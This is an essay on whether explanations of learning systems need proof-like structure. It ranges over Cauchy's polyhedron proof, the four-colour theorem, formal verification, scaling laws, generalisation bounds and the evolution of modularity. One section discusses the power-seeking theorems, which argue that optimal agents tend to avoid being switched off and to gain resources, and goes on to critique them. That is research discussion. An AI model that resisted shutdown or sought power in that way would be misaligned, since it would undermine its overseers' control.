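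Cauchy's proof lacked precision. He thought the removals were trivial for any solid, and according to Lakatos he couldn't imagine one that was not a deformed sphere. People found the missing assumptions informally, by imagining rubber sheets and looking at crystals. But informal criticism was slow to spread. Poinsot, a leading geometer, still didn't know about the picture frame in 1858, and in 1890 the mathematician de Jonquières wrote that Cauchy's proof should have ended all doubt. A modern proof checker would have rejected the flattening step until somebody supplied an assumption to justify it. That supports the usefulness claim, although the mathematicians who found the exceptions did so without a proof checker.

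An argument can also be made precise just by redefining its terms. A pupil called Delta answers each counterexample by redefining "polyhedron" to exclude it. He argues that the hollow cube is really two polyhedra, and that two tetrahedra joined along an edge (6 − 11 + 8 = 3) don't count because four faces meet at the shared edge. Another pupil suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2. It would then be exactly clear where the formula applies, but nobody would learn anything from it. An argument about learning systems could go wrong in the same way if its supporters decided what counted as modular by checking whether the argument worked.

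### What proofs give besides certainty

In 1852 Francis Guthrie, colouring a map of the counties of England, noticed that four colours were enough to give neighbouring counties different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that this is true of any flat map. They compiled a list of well over a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that every map contains at least one of them. A computer then checked that none of these arrangements could occur in a smallest map needing five colours. Appel and Haken acknowledged that nobody could check the proof without a computer, and thought it conceivable that no traditional proof exists.

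The proof of the four-color theorem was controversial. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the geometer Thurston (1994) thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness and came from mathematicians also wanting to understand why the theorem was true. He compared them to people new to computers who print out the first 10,000 primes and then realise they didn't want a list of answers. Two decades after the proof, Thomas's *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* still described the result as "not yet fully understood".

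A weaker theorem shows what people were missing. Six colours are enough for any flat map, and the proof is short. Put a capital in each country and a road between the capitals of each pair of neighbours. The roads divide the map into regions with at least three sides, and each road counts as a side twice, so 3F ≤ 2E. Euler's formula then gives

E ≤ 3V − 6

Each road has two ends, so the average capital has 2E/V roads, which is less than six. So at least one country has at most five neighbours. We can set that country aside, colour the rest with six colours by the same method, and then put it back. Its neighbours use at most five colours, so one is free.

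Someone who wants to colour a map on a torus can see what to change in the six-colour argument. Euler's total is 0 on a torus, so the average number of neighbours can reach six. At least one country therefore has no more than six neighbours, and seven colours are enough. Some maps on a torus need all seven. For flat maps, Appel and Haken's proof gives a better answer, four colours instead of six, but using their method on a torus would mean compiling and checking another list. Thomas also reports that their approach led to a new proof and to progress on some generalisations. Still, the six-colour argument has much more of the structure that Wentworth asked for.

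Thurston argued that mathematics is reliable mainly because people think carefully about ideas, and that they are better at sensing a weak point in a proof than at checking its formal correctness. He did not want weaker standards of proof. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) adds that he was defending his own work, which people often forget. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his geometrization theorem as an example of speculative mathematics. Their reply, *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, warned that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience. Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor, in *As Thurston Says*, object more broadly to drawing conclusions from quotations by famous mathematicians, whose opinions about proof differ and change. The comparison between four and six colours is better evidence for Thurston's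 point than his testimony, because readers can try to adapt both proofs themselves.

### Recovering the plan

The philosophers Hamami and Morris, in *Understanding in Mathematics*, give a more exact account of what a reader gains by understanding a proof. They start from Henri Poincaré's remark that most people want to know why the steps come in the order they do, as well as whether each step is correct. On their account, understanding a proof means reconstructing its plan, which is a tree with the theorem at the top. Each goal branches into smaller goals until every branch ends in a single inference. The reader has to recover the tree and be able to reproduce the reasoning that led from each goal to the smaller ones.

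Their example is a proof that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n. The plan is to treat even and odd numbers separately. If n = 2k, the expression equals 2(2k² + 3k). If n = 2k + 1, it equals 2(2k² + 5k + 2). Both are multiples of 2.

A reader could check this algebra and still not know what would happen if the 3 became a 4. They could work it out by asking why the proof treats odd and even n separately. When n is odd, n² and 3n are both odd, so their sum is even. The 3 matters only because it is odd, so n² + mn is even for every n whenever m is odd. If m is even, the claim fails at n = 1, where the expression equals the odd number 1 + m. The claim therefore holds exactly when m is odd, and finding this condition required no new proof plan.

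Structure makes an argument adaptable because a person who knows which goal each step serves can replace a step that has stopped working and keep the rest of the argument. This is how the extra cut made Cauchy's proof work for the picture frame.

### Does an informal proof stand in for a formal one?

Many philosophers and mathematicians hold that an informal proof is correct only if a formal derivation corresponds to it. DeDeo and Duede (2026) call this the Standard View in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* and ask what the correspondence consists of. On this view, Wentworth's "informal mathematical arguments" are correct only if formal versions exist, though nobody has to write them out.

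They use a faulty proof that there is no largest prime. Suppose N is the largest prime. The product of all the whole numbers from 1 to N, plus 1, is not divisible by any number from 2 to N, so it must be a larger prime. The last step is wrong, because when N = 5 the result is 121, which is 11 × 11. The theorem is true, and people have proved it in Lean, but that formal proof doesn't justify the faulty argument.

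DeDeo and Duede argue that a formal proof supports a particular informal one only if it represents the theorem's terms adequately and tracks the steps of the argument. An early attempt to formalise a theorem about primes in Isabelle, another proof language, followed the informal steps but defined "prime" in a way that no number satisfied, so the theorem applied to nothing. Steps are hard to compare because formal proofs are much more detailed. One paper of about 13,000 words has 17 named results, while its Lean version has at least 910 separate declarations. DeDeo and Duede conclude that people establish that the two proofs correspond by gathering evidence, for example by testing definitions on odd cases, and never with deductive certainty. A formal theorem about modularity would have the same limitation, because someone would have to judge whether its definition matched what engineers and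 biologists mean by the word.

Weatherall and Wolfson (2024), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to be valuable. It isn't sufficient because a correct proof can be about something of no interest, or be beyond anyone's understanding. Part of their case that it isn't necessary is that mistakes can be productive. Poincaré founded algebraic topology with papers full of errors, and one false claim about how to recognise a three-dimensional sphere led him to the Poincaré conjecture, which occupied mathematicians for a century.

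Weatherall and Wolfson accept the objection that a seriously mistaken proof is not a proof. Poincaré's errors were also failures of ordinary rigour, so they are no reason to prefer informal proofs to formal ones. Much of the errors' value came from someone finding out exactly what was false, which takes precision. Someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true, perhaps because a piece of equipment depends on it, may reasonably not care whether anyone understands the proof.

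AI systems can now write formal proofs. DeDeo and Duede discuss a case from February 2026, when AI tools from the company Math, Inc. unexpectedly finished formalising Maryna Viazovska's solution to the problem of packing spheres as densely as possible in eight dimensions. A group of mathematicians had been working on the formalisation to understand her work better and build libraries for later projects. The logician Jeremy Avigad judged the formalisation "close to worthless" on its own, because nobody had doubted the result. People already had a proof they could follow, so the case doesn't show whether they would understand one that a machine had found for itself. A smaller example from DeDeo and Duede comes closer to testing this. AlphaProof, an AI system for proving theorems, produces valid Lean proofs that there is no largest prime, but their steps don't obviously match anything a person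 would do.

### Four questions an argument can fail

The objector's dilemma was that Wentworth's phrase demands too much on a strict reading and excludes nothing on a loose one. Whether his criteria exclude anything is easier to see if they become questions:

1. Terms: could people who disagree about the conclusion still agree on which cases it covers?
2. Conditions: does the argument identify the conditions it relies on, and the steps that use them?
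3. Boundary: is there a known case where one of those conditions fails and the result fails too?
4. Adaptation: if a condition changes, can someone rework the steps that used it and keep the rest?

The table applies these questions to two of the proofs above and to the loose story that living things are modular because modular things are easier to change.

| | Loose story | Cauchy's proof with its assumptions added | Appel and Haken's proof |
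|---|---|---|---|
| **Terms** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Conditions** | No | Yes | Yes, though hard to trace through the cases |
| **Boundary** | No | Yes: the hollow cube, the jointed frame and the stacked cubes | Yes: some maps on a torus need seven colours |
| **Adaptation** | No | Yes | In part |

The loose story may well be true, but it does not specify which changes are easier or why selection would reward them. If someone found an organism without modules, a defender could reply that it had never needed to change, and the story gives us no way to judge whether that reply is fair. The criteria therefore exclude some stories that many sensible people would accept as explanations.

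The four questions also distinguish having the shape of a proof from being accepted as one. Cauchy's original version fails the question about conditions, although many mathematicians considered it conclusive for most of the nineteenth century. Appel and Haken's proof is sound but only partly adaptable. The rule of counting reversals along a row of gears, stated in words, passes all four. It covers any row of meshed gears, and it fails if one gear slides out of place. It can also be adapted to include belts, since a belt that makes two wheels turn the same way doesn't count as a reversal.

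Wentworth can therefore avoid both sides of the dilemma, though he still has to show that the excluded explanations are inadequate for learning systems.

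## The argument that learning systems need proof-shaped explanations

Wentworth has never set out his argument step by step, which is partly why the objector thought he had only restated his claim. But *The Plan* contains most of the pieces, and they fit together like this:

1. Engineers need to predict and design learning systems unlike the ones they have observed.
2. Only gears-level models keep working when systems change that much.
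3. What a selection process produces depends on quantities spread over many dimensions, and people track such quantities badly in words.
4. A gears-level explanation of what selection produces must therefore have the shape of a proof.

The first two steps give a reason to want gears-level understanding in any branch of engineering. Only the claim about dimensions distinguishes learning systems from other engineered systems. Wentworth implies this claim in his remarks about broad solutions but doesn't state it explicitly.

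### Systems unlike the ones observed

Wentworth doubts that engineers can solve AI alignment by building something, testing it and fixing whatever goes wrong. If that method always worked, they would have little use for theory. But a company can test many versions of its website and still lose money if it measures the wrong thing, and nobody will reach the moon by extending the range of gliders. He contrasts alignment with launching satellites, where engineers already know the main subproblems and which approximations are safe, and can expect both to carry over to the next mission.

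Wentworth later described an engineer in 1600 who wants to build a tower a mile high. He thinks the engineer should spend most of the time testing materials and working out how structures carry loads, and build the tower only near the end. A reader agreed about testing the components but thought the engineer would also want to build a series of smaller towers first. Wentworth's original post allows for test structures too, so they disagree mainly about how much effort should go into them.

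Some historical examples support the reader's side. In a debate about whether formal proofs could make AI safe, one participant pointed out that central banks are centuries older than macroeconomic theory, that gambling is millennia older than probability theory, and that codebreakers defeated the Enigma machine without a formal theory of information. As a counterexample, the same participant noted that Gödel, Church and Turing worked out the theory of computation decades before anyone designed a modern processor. A comparison between two blockchains was less clear. Ethereum's developers moved fast and its users lost hundreds of millions of dollars to hackers, yet it stayed well ahead of Cardano, whose founders had left Ethereum to build something easier to verify formally. Ethereum had also come first, which might explain its lead.

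Deep learning is a harder case for Wentworth, because engineers have improved neural networks enormously by trial and error with fairly little theory. A mathematician who argues for more theory in alignment research concedes this and says it happened because software experiments are cheap. But the mathematician argues that some mistakes with advanced AI could do too much damage, so people will have to learn more from fewer trials. Wentworth replies that if ten rounds of testing have missed a problem, ten more will probably miss it too.

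How much someone needs to predict unfamiliar systems depends on what they are building. An engineer who wants a better image classifier can easily measure how often each version fails, and may never need to know why one design beats another. The need is much stronger where failures are damaging or hard to see.

### Models that survive a change of conditions

Wentworth's reason for preferring gears is that a curve fitted to old networks may fail on a new one. The best counterexample is scaling laws, which are themselves curves fitted to the losses of many trained networks. Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at the AI company DeepMind. The largest had about 16 billion parameters. One of their methods was to fit this formula:

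L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and L is the predicted loss. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which would take a similar amount of computing. DeepMind built the smaller model, Chinchilla, and it did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. Chinchilla was more than four times the size of any model in the fitted data, yet DeepMind could predict that it would do well without knowing how language models work inside.

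In Wentworth's defence, Chinchilla was larger than the fitted models but otherwise much like them. The formula has no term for the network's design or the kind of text it learns from, so an engineer who changes either cannot tell from the formula whether the constants will still hold. The formula also predicts only the loss. A curve for modularity would have the same limits.

Gears-level models leave things out too. As an extreme case of the demand for gears, a commenter on the 2021 post suggested deriving the behaviour of the bacterium *E. coli* from quantum chemistry, and estimated that this would probably take more energy than the Milky Way can supply. Any practical model therefore has to stop at some level of detail and rely on fudge factors and preconceptions below it, so anyone who inspects its gears closely enough will find parts it doesn't explain.

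Wentworth already accepts that every model treats its lowest-level pieces as black boxes, and a watchmaker doesn't need to know about atoms. But the commenter is right that a gears-level model can fail because of what its pieces contain. For example, someone who can predict what the switch on Wentworth's gearbox will do may be wrong on a cold night if the grease stiffens and their model treats friction as fixed.

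A gears-level model therefore stays accurate when the connections between parts change, as long as each part behaves as it did before, whereas a black-box model stays accurate only if the whole system's behaviour doesn't change. Engineers often rearrange familiar parts to get new behaviour, so they have good reason to prefer gears-level models. Wentworth's argument doesn't depend on the stronger claim that no other kind of model stays accurate after such changes. Preferring gears-level models doesn't by itself give engineers a reason to want mathematics.

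### Quantities over many dimensions

Wentworth expects selection to favour breadth, which is measured by volume, and volume in many dimensions is hard to judge from a drawing of a valley.

Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters and two good solutions, A and B, each surrounded by a box-shaped region where the loss stays low. A's box is 10% wider than B's in 900 directions and half as wide in the other 100. The ratio of their volumes is

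1.1^900 × 0.5^100 ≈ 1.4 × 10^7

so A's box is about 14 million times larger. If A's box were 40% as wide as B's in those 100 directions, instead of half as wide, the ratio would be

1.1^900 × 0.4^100 ≈ 0.003

and B's box would be about 350 times larger. In words, the two cases sound the same: A is slightly wider in most directions and much narrower in a few. Someone who reasons in words can say that a search will favour the broader solution but can't tell which one that is.

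The example supports the claim that such quantities are hard to track in words, although real regions of low loss are not boxes and a local search doesn't sample the whole space evenly. The calculation also depends heavily on good measurements, since a small error in the widths would reverse the answer. The mathematician quoted earlier expects most models in alignment to rest on parameters known only to within an order of magnitude, and isn't sure how much numerical precision will help. With estimates that rough, the calculation might mainly show that nobody can yet tell which solution is broader.

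The mathematician's case for theory relies more on other advantages. It grew out of a conversation with a colleague who asked what people could do without a mathematical theory. The mathematician answered that they had made a sandwich that morning. The colleague replied that the ingredients were presumably arranged slightly differently than before, so making the sandwich had also required extrapolation. The exchange raises the question of why informal reasoning should be trusted for making a sandwich but not for judging the risks of AI.

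The mathematician answered that making food resembles tasks people have faced throughout their evolution, depends on tastes they already share, and allows as many attempts as anyone likes. Questions about what kinds of intelligent agent are possible have none of these features. When a subject is this unfamiliar, mathematics lets other people check and extend an argument without guessing what its terms mean. It also helps people see their own reasoning, which matters because they often believe things for reasons they aren't aware of. And it gives them a better standard of simplicity than intuition, which for thousands of years led people to explain natural events by the wishes of human-like beings. Computers can also run the resulting models.

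Careful definitions in ordinary language would provide some of the same benefits, especially the first two. So this is a good case for precision but a weaker one for mathematics. The mathematician also admitted having no mathematical theory of why mathematics helps.

### Whether minds have a compact theory

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, questioned the hope behind this kind of theory in *Realism about rationality* (2018). He contrasted momentum, which physicists can define exactly and use in short laws that apply almost everywhere, with evolutionary fitness. Fitness is a useful idea in biology, but it depends on countless details of an organism's body and surroundings, and no short formula accounts for all of them. Ngo thought that intelligence was probably more like fitness, and that people who expected a simple and powerful theory of it were treating it like momentum.

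A reader of Wentworth's 2025 post gave a smaller example from chemistry. Chemists can reproduce methanol's freezing point, about −98 °C, by simulating the molecules on a computer. But nobody has an intuitive explanation of why it isn't −96 °C, and a diagram of the causes would have arrows going in every direction. Another reader thought that rules of thumb and comparisons with other molecules might at least explain why it isn't −108 °C. A third, more pessimistic about minds, compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy.

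Wentworth replies that a system often looks like a mess because someone has chosen the wrong way to describe it. A researcher who tries to represent a neural network as a decision tree, a long series of yes-or-no questions, will need an enormous tree and may mistake its complexity for the network's. His favourite example of a good description is of a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time the only information useful for predicting the gas is the number of molecules, their total energy and the volume of the box. An alien would have to use the same three quantities. They describe the gas only approximately, but Wentworth thinks an approximation is good enough if it holds in the conditions that matter.

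A gas is an easy case because its molecules are interchangeable and collisions erase their history, whereas organisms and trained networks keep traces of their history. Another of Wentworth's readers compared fish fins with dolphin flippers. Both steer the animal, but a fish's fin has thin parallel rays moved by muscles inside the body, while a dolphin's flipper contains finger bones inherited from an ancestor that walked on land. Selection made it likely that the animal would have something to steer with, and ancestry determined its structure. A short theory might explain the general tendency even if explaining a particular fin or flipper requires a long history.

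If Ngo is right even about general tendencies, that doesn't favor verbal explanations over mathematical ones, because a system too complicated for a short theorem is also too complicated for a paragraph. Researchers would have to rely on simulations and experiments, as chemists do with methanol.

### Precise theorems that explain nothing

A proof isn't necessarily a better way than words to track volumes in a thousand dimensions, even if words are a bad way to do it. In the theory of generalisation, which is about how well a network performs on examples it wasn't trained on, a theorem can be true and still be useless.

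The simplest results set a limit on how much worse a network will do on new examples than on its training examples. Start with a single function that someone chose before seeing any data. Given n random training examples, the probability that its training error is more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2nε²). A network's function is chosen by training, after the data arrive, so the theorem has to cover every function the network could have become. If there are M of them, the probability that at least one is misleading is at most M times as large. Setting this probability equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

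true error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

For a network with 1.6 million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, M is about 2 to the power of 51 million, and ln M is about 35 million. With 50,000 training images, the square root is about 19. An error rate can't be higher than 1, so the theorem is correct but gives the engineer no useful limit on the error rate.

Zhang, Bengio, Hardt and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, found that more precise arithmetic would not fix bounds of this type. They trained a network of about that size on 50,000 small pictures in ten categories. It learned to classify all of them correctly, and got about 86% of new pictures right. When they gave the training pictures random labels, the same network learned all of those too, but got only about 10% of new pictures right, the rate expected from guessing.

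A bound that depends only on the size of the training set and the functions a network could learn has to hold for both random and real labels. With random labels, the training error was zero and the true error was about 0.9, so no such bound can guarantee a true error below about 0.9 for a network with no training errors. Such a bound therefore can't explain why the true error was only about 0.14 with real labels.

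Andrew Gordon Wilson replied in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that older theory already contains better tools. The derivation above shares out the probability of failure equally among all the functions. A theorist can instead give each function h a share δP(h), where the values of P add up to no more than 1. The rest of the derivation stays the same, and the result is

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

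Simple functions can now have larger shares and so tighter bounds. One choice is P(h) = 2^(−b), where b is the length in bits of the function's description in a code the theorist fixed in advance. Suppose, for illustration, that someone could compress the network trained on real labels to 8,000 bits. With δ at 0.05, its true error would be at most 0.24 above its training error. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels usually can't be described in fewer than about 166,000 bits, because each label is one of ten equally likely options and so takes about 3.3 bits. The square root for that network is more than 1, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee.

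In Wilson's view, a network can be flexible enough to memorise noise and still be biased toward simple solutions when the data have structure. The argument for the improved bound also has structure in Wentworth's sense, since theorists changed one step and kept the others. But the bound applies to a network after training and compression, so it doesn't explain why gradient descent finds a network that can be compressed. One attempt to explain this was the idea of flat minima, which are solutions whose loss stays low over a large region of nearby parameter settings.

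Theorists also disagree about which questions are worth asking. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar (2025) argue that there is little evidence that some of the field's favourite puzzles arise in practical uses of neural networks. They think explaining such a puzzle is worthwhile mainly if it helps to test or improve a broader theory.

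Another researcher wrote in 2025 that the debate in AI safety is too often about whether theory is good or bad. The researcher had seen projects with fashionable keywords but no real content win funding, and had also seen people dismiss modest improvements to known methods as too theoretical. Even good theorists may keep extending a favourite programme long after it has stopped producing new ideas. But scientists have also made great discoveries by pursuing ideas they found elegant, even when their colleagues thought them useless. Physicists and mathematicians have built up shared experience of when to look for deeper theory and when to get on with calculating, but the researcher thinks people studying modern AI have not yet done the same.

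### Whether the explanation has to be a proof

A simulation can track quantities in a thousand dimensions without proving anything, so the argument from dimensions supports the usefulness claim, that formal models help, more directly than the shape claim. But a simulation gives results only for the cases someone runs. An engineer who wants to know whether the next network will be modular needs a reason to think it resembles those cases in the ways that matter, and stating that reason clearly means stating the conditions of an argument.

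It is less clear how precise the argument has to be before people can test it. This question was central to a dispute about shard theory, which describes a trained agent as a collection of motivations that different situations activate. A critic complained that the theory's supporters used words like "motivations" without defining them, and couldn't tell whether the theory ruled out a rival description of the agent as a set of subagents that each have a utility function.

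A supporter replied that the theory was informal but its predictions could still be graded. The supporter had predicted how a network would behave in mazes after training in which it had often found cheese in the top right-hand corner. One prediction, which anyone can check by watching, was that the network would tend to head for that corner and look for cheese once there. But a correct prediction supports shard theory over the rival description only if the rival implies different behavior, and without definitions nobody could tell whether it did. The supporter agreed that the theory needed more precision and had studied the maze network partly for that reason.

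Wentworth's later posts neither withdraw his claim about proofs nor give the missing argument for it, but they make a stronger demand about a related matter. In the 2022 update to *The Plan*, he discussed interpretability, the attempt to work out what the structures inside a neural network represent. He wrote that it was "approximately-useless" to interpret a structure as a phrase in ordinary language with no clear mathematical structure attached, or as ad hoc mathematics that doesn't divide the world in a natural way. In 2023 he added that mathematical representations, including computer code, are basically the only ones that make robust engineering possible. One reader couldn't imagine how anyone would begin to represent helpfulness in Python.

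In 2021 Wentworth was willing to accept informal mathematical arguments about why selection produces certain properties. His later demand is about the language people use to describe what a network has learned, so he could consistently hold both views, though neither follows from the other.

His own attempts to put theory into practice have had mixed results. In 2022 he reported that theory was progressing faster than he had expected and practice slightly slower. He called this a possible "red flag" that theory was losing touch with reality, though he wasn't yet worried. Attempts to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world on a grid, had basically failed, but a related calculation in an image-generating network had worked well. He and his colleague David Lorell later spent three or four months trying to turn the theory into an image editor by the quickest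 methods they could find. The editor didn't work very well, and they came to see the project as a major mistake because it taught them so little. These failures don't refute the theory, but they are evidence about whether it captures anything engineers can use.

### Formalising too early

Formal work can also go wrong at the start, when someone chooses a definition. In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, Shimi (2021) described two ways this happens to researchers who, like him, come from mathematics or theoretical computer science. "Deconfusion" is his field's word for making a muddled idea clear enough to reason about.

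The first trap is to rush to a mathematical definition and then study the definition instead of the idea. Shimi had done this with goal-directedness, the property of behaving as if one were pursuing a goal, and Wentworth pointed out the problem with his formal definition. Shimi had also written a post arguing that he hardly needed to consider what the concept was for, but later decided he was wrong.

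The second trap is to judge a definition by the standards of pure mathematics. Mathematicians admire elegant, general results and often work with sophisticated objects. Shimi thought that a definition meant to clear up confusion should first be accurate, and usually needs only basic tools such as graphs and probability. If a problem arises only in ordinary Euclidean space, a researcher has little reason to look for the weakest assumptions under which the definition still makes sense.

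Most of Shimi's remedies help researchers keep the original idea in mind. One is to imagine that the definition has failed and look for the reason. Shimi did this by searching for cases in which his definition barely distinguished a goal from its opposite. Researchers can also list examples that should and shouldn't count, build several toy models that contradict each other, or stay informal for longer. Wentworth recommended starting from one practical use of the concept at a time, then unifying the results. He expected people to need at least three uses, as different from one another as possible. Shimi thought philosophers and most social scientists should instead build more mathematical models, since they were already suspicious of formalisation.

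A commenter defended early formalisation as a test of understanding. Someone who really understands a property should be able to write a program that has it, even if the program has no other use, and someone who can't may still be confused. Shimi agreed that people should be able to write a program or a mathematical model for a concept they fully understand. But he pointed out that researchers had made good use of ideas such as deception long before anyone could formalise them.

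Under the commenter's test, failing to write the program is a sign that something is missing, but succeeding doesn't show that the program captures the intended idea. The early Isabelle proof mentioned above used a formal definition of "prime" that was valid code, even though no number satisfied it. Wentworth seems to agree, since he has called ad hoc definitions the main way inexperienced theorists go wrong.

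### The power-seeking theorems

People who worry about advanced AI often argue that a system with almost any goal would try to gain resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it achieve that goal. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2021) turned a version of this argument into theorems.

A small example shows how the proofs work. An agent stands between two doors. The left door leads to one outcome, being switched off. The right door leads to a hall from which the agent can reach any one of three other outcomes. Each outcome brings a different reward, and the agent always chooses the best. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four outcomes. In 18 of them, the highest reward is beyond the right door, so an optimal agent goes right in three quarters of the cases, whatever the four rewards are. The general theorems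 use the same idea of swapping rewards between outcomes to show that optimal agents tend to keep their options open.

Shimi listed Turner's work among the best recent examples of formal deconfusion, and noted that it needed only simple arguments about symmetry. It also does well on the four questions from the previous section. Its terms are clear, and so are its conditions: the agent acts optimally, and every assignment of rewards counts equally. A case outside those conditions is easy to find. If someone deliberately puts the highest reward behind the left door, the agent will go left. The argument can also be adapted. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli kept the argument from symmetry but replaced optimality with a weaker condition, that changing a system's parameters can redirect its choices towards different outcomes.

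However, trained systems may not meet the original conditions. Engineers don't choose a reward at random from all possible assignments. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward in the situations that came up, and the resulting network may be far from optimal or may not pursue the reward at all. Turner later criticised the 2021 paper along these lines, because theorems about optimal agents reveal little about the agents that training produces.

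The informal argument has the same weakness, but it is harder to see. "Almost any goal" sounds like a statement about the goals an AI system might really have, while in the theorem, it is clear that someone has to decide how to count goals. Applying either version to a trained network requires knowing which goals and habits gradient descent tends to produce, and neither includes a premise about that.

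## Why evolved and trained systems are modular

Biologists had been trying to explain modularity for years before Wentworth chose it as his example of a property that needs a proof-shaped explanation. Parts of a protein can keep their function when researchers fuse them to another protein, and manipulating particular genes can turn a fly's antennae into legs. But genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution by repeatedly mutating a population of designs and keeping the best, rarely produce modular designs. In an earlier post, *Evolution of Modularity*, Wentworth asks what real evolution has that these programs lack.

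*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) explains why evolutionary simulations produce tangled, non-modular designs. Among designs that do the job, tangled ones far outnumber modular ones and are usually slightly better. Even if a simulation starts with a modular design, there are so many ways to add a link between modules that one of them will almost always raise fitness.

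Simulated organisms usually evolve to be non-modular, even though they too would benefit from being easy to change. This is a problem for the informal explanation that living things are modular because modular things are easier to change. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) add in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* that this benefit comes only in the long term, so selection for it is indirect and may be too weak to explain how modular living things are.

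### Measuring modularity

Most of this research uses a score based on the work of Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan. Someone divides a network into modules and calculates

Q = Σ [l/L − (d/2L)²]

The sum runs over the modules. L is the number of edges (connections) in the whole network, l is the number inside the module, and d is the number of edge ends attached to the module's nodes (its total degree). The first term is the share of all edges that lie inside the module. The second is roughly the share that would lie there if someone cut every edge in half and rejoined the halves at random.

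Take two triangles joined by one edge. There are seven edges in all. Each triangle contains three of them and has a total degree of 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] ≈ 0.36

Other divisions score lower. Moving either node on the joining edge to the other module lowers Q to 0.12. Moving any other node lowers it to 0.03, and treating the whole network as one module gives 0. A computer therefore searches for the division with the highest Q and uses that Q as the network's score.

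Sparse networks can get a high modularity score by chance, so some researchers compare a network's score with the average for networks whose edges are assigned at random. The score also doesn't measure what the modules do. A network could divide neatly into two halves that don't correspond to the two halves of its task.

### Goals that change but share parts

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon suggested that the simulations lacked the right kind of changing environment. They evolved circuits made of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. One typical goal was (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z), which is true when x differs from y and w differs from z. When the goal stayed the same, evolution typically produced a compact, non-modular circuit of ten gates.

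Kashtan and Alon then switched the goal every 20 generations between this one and a version with OR in place of AND. The circuits now typically evolved three modules, one for each XOR and one to combine the results. The modular example used 11 gates, one more than the non-modular one. After a switch, evolution could keep the XOR modules and rewire the module that combined their results.

Circuits also reached a perfect solution in fewer generations when the goal kept changing. The speedup grew roughly as T^0.7, where T is the number of generations needed under a constant goal. A goal that takes ten times as many generations as another when held constant therefore takes only about twice as many with switching. Switching between random goals with no parts in common usually produced neither modules nor good solutions.

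*Evolution of Modularity* concludes that organisms evolve modules that match the modules in their environment. This is easy to remember, but it doesn't explain how a goal can affect which design evolves while that goal is absent.

### What the linear model shows

Kashtan and colleagues built a model simple enough to solve on paper. The organism is a matrix A, a square table of numbers that turns a list of inputs v into a list of outputs Av. A goal consists of some inputs and the outputs u they should produce. For a single pair, fitness is

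F = F₀ − ε × (sum of the squared entries of A) − (squared distance between Av and u)

F₀ is the highest possible benefit, and ε is a small number that sets the penalty for maintaining connections. A is modular if its non-zero entries form blocks along the diagonal, so that each group of outputs depends only on its own group of inputs.

Suppose there are two inputs and two outputs, and the input (1, 1) should produce the output (1, 1). The top row of A then has to satisfy a₁₁ + a₁₂ = 1. Both the modular matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the non-modular matrix in which every entry is ½ satisfy this. The squared entries add up to 2 in the modular matrix and only 1 in the non-modular one, so the non-modular matrix is fitter.

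A second goal, that the input (1, −1) should produce (1, −1), requires the top row to satisfy a₁₁ − a₁₂ = 1. On a graph of a₁₁ against a₁₂, each goal's solutions lie on a straight line, and the lines cross at (1, 0), the top row of the modular matrix. When the goals alternate, evolution moves towards one line and then the other, and ends up near the crossing.

The model also explains the speedup. Kashtan and colleagues assumed that A changes in proportion to the slope of the fitness function. Under a constant goal, A first moves quickly to the line, at a rate of 2(2 + ε), because wrong outputs greatly reduce fitness. It then moves slowly along the line, at a rate of 2ε, because solutions there differ in fitness only through the small penalty ε. If ε is 0.001, getting to the line takes about a quarter of a time unit and moving along it takes about 500. With rapid switching, the average fitness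 has a steep slope in every direction, and the corresponding time is about half a unit.

Kashtan and colleagues proved a version of this for any number of dimensions. If the goals share a modular solution, and together they contain enough independent inputs to leave only one solution, rapid switching leads quickly to that solution. They also showed what happens when a condition fails:

- If the goal stops changing, or changes more slowly than the time 1/ε, the modules gradually disappear.
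- If the goals are random, they usually have no common solution, and evolution circles around a point that satisfies none of them well.
- If the goals share a solution that isn't modular, evolution finds it quickly and no modules appear.

An example of the last case keeps the first goal but requires the input (1, −1) to produce (0, 0). Now a₁₁ must equal a₁₂, and the only common solution is the non-modular matrix in which every entry is ½. So switching between goals explains why evolution quickly finds a solution they share, but it produces a modular matrix only if that shared solution is modular.

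However, the model leaves out an important feature of the original experiment, which is that the goals conflict. A circuit can't compute AND and OR with the same output, so it has to be rewired after each switch. The model's linear system can satisfy both goals at once, and alternating between them quickly has the same effect as presenting all their inputs and outputs together. Kashtan and colleagues came closer to the original experiment by using goals whose modules differed slightly. The matrix still became modular, then moved back and forth between the two versions.

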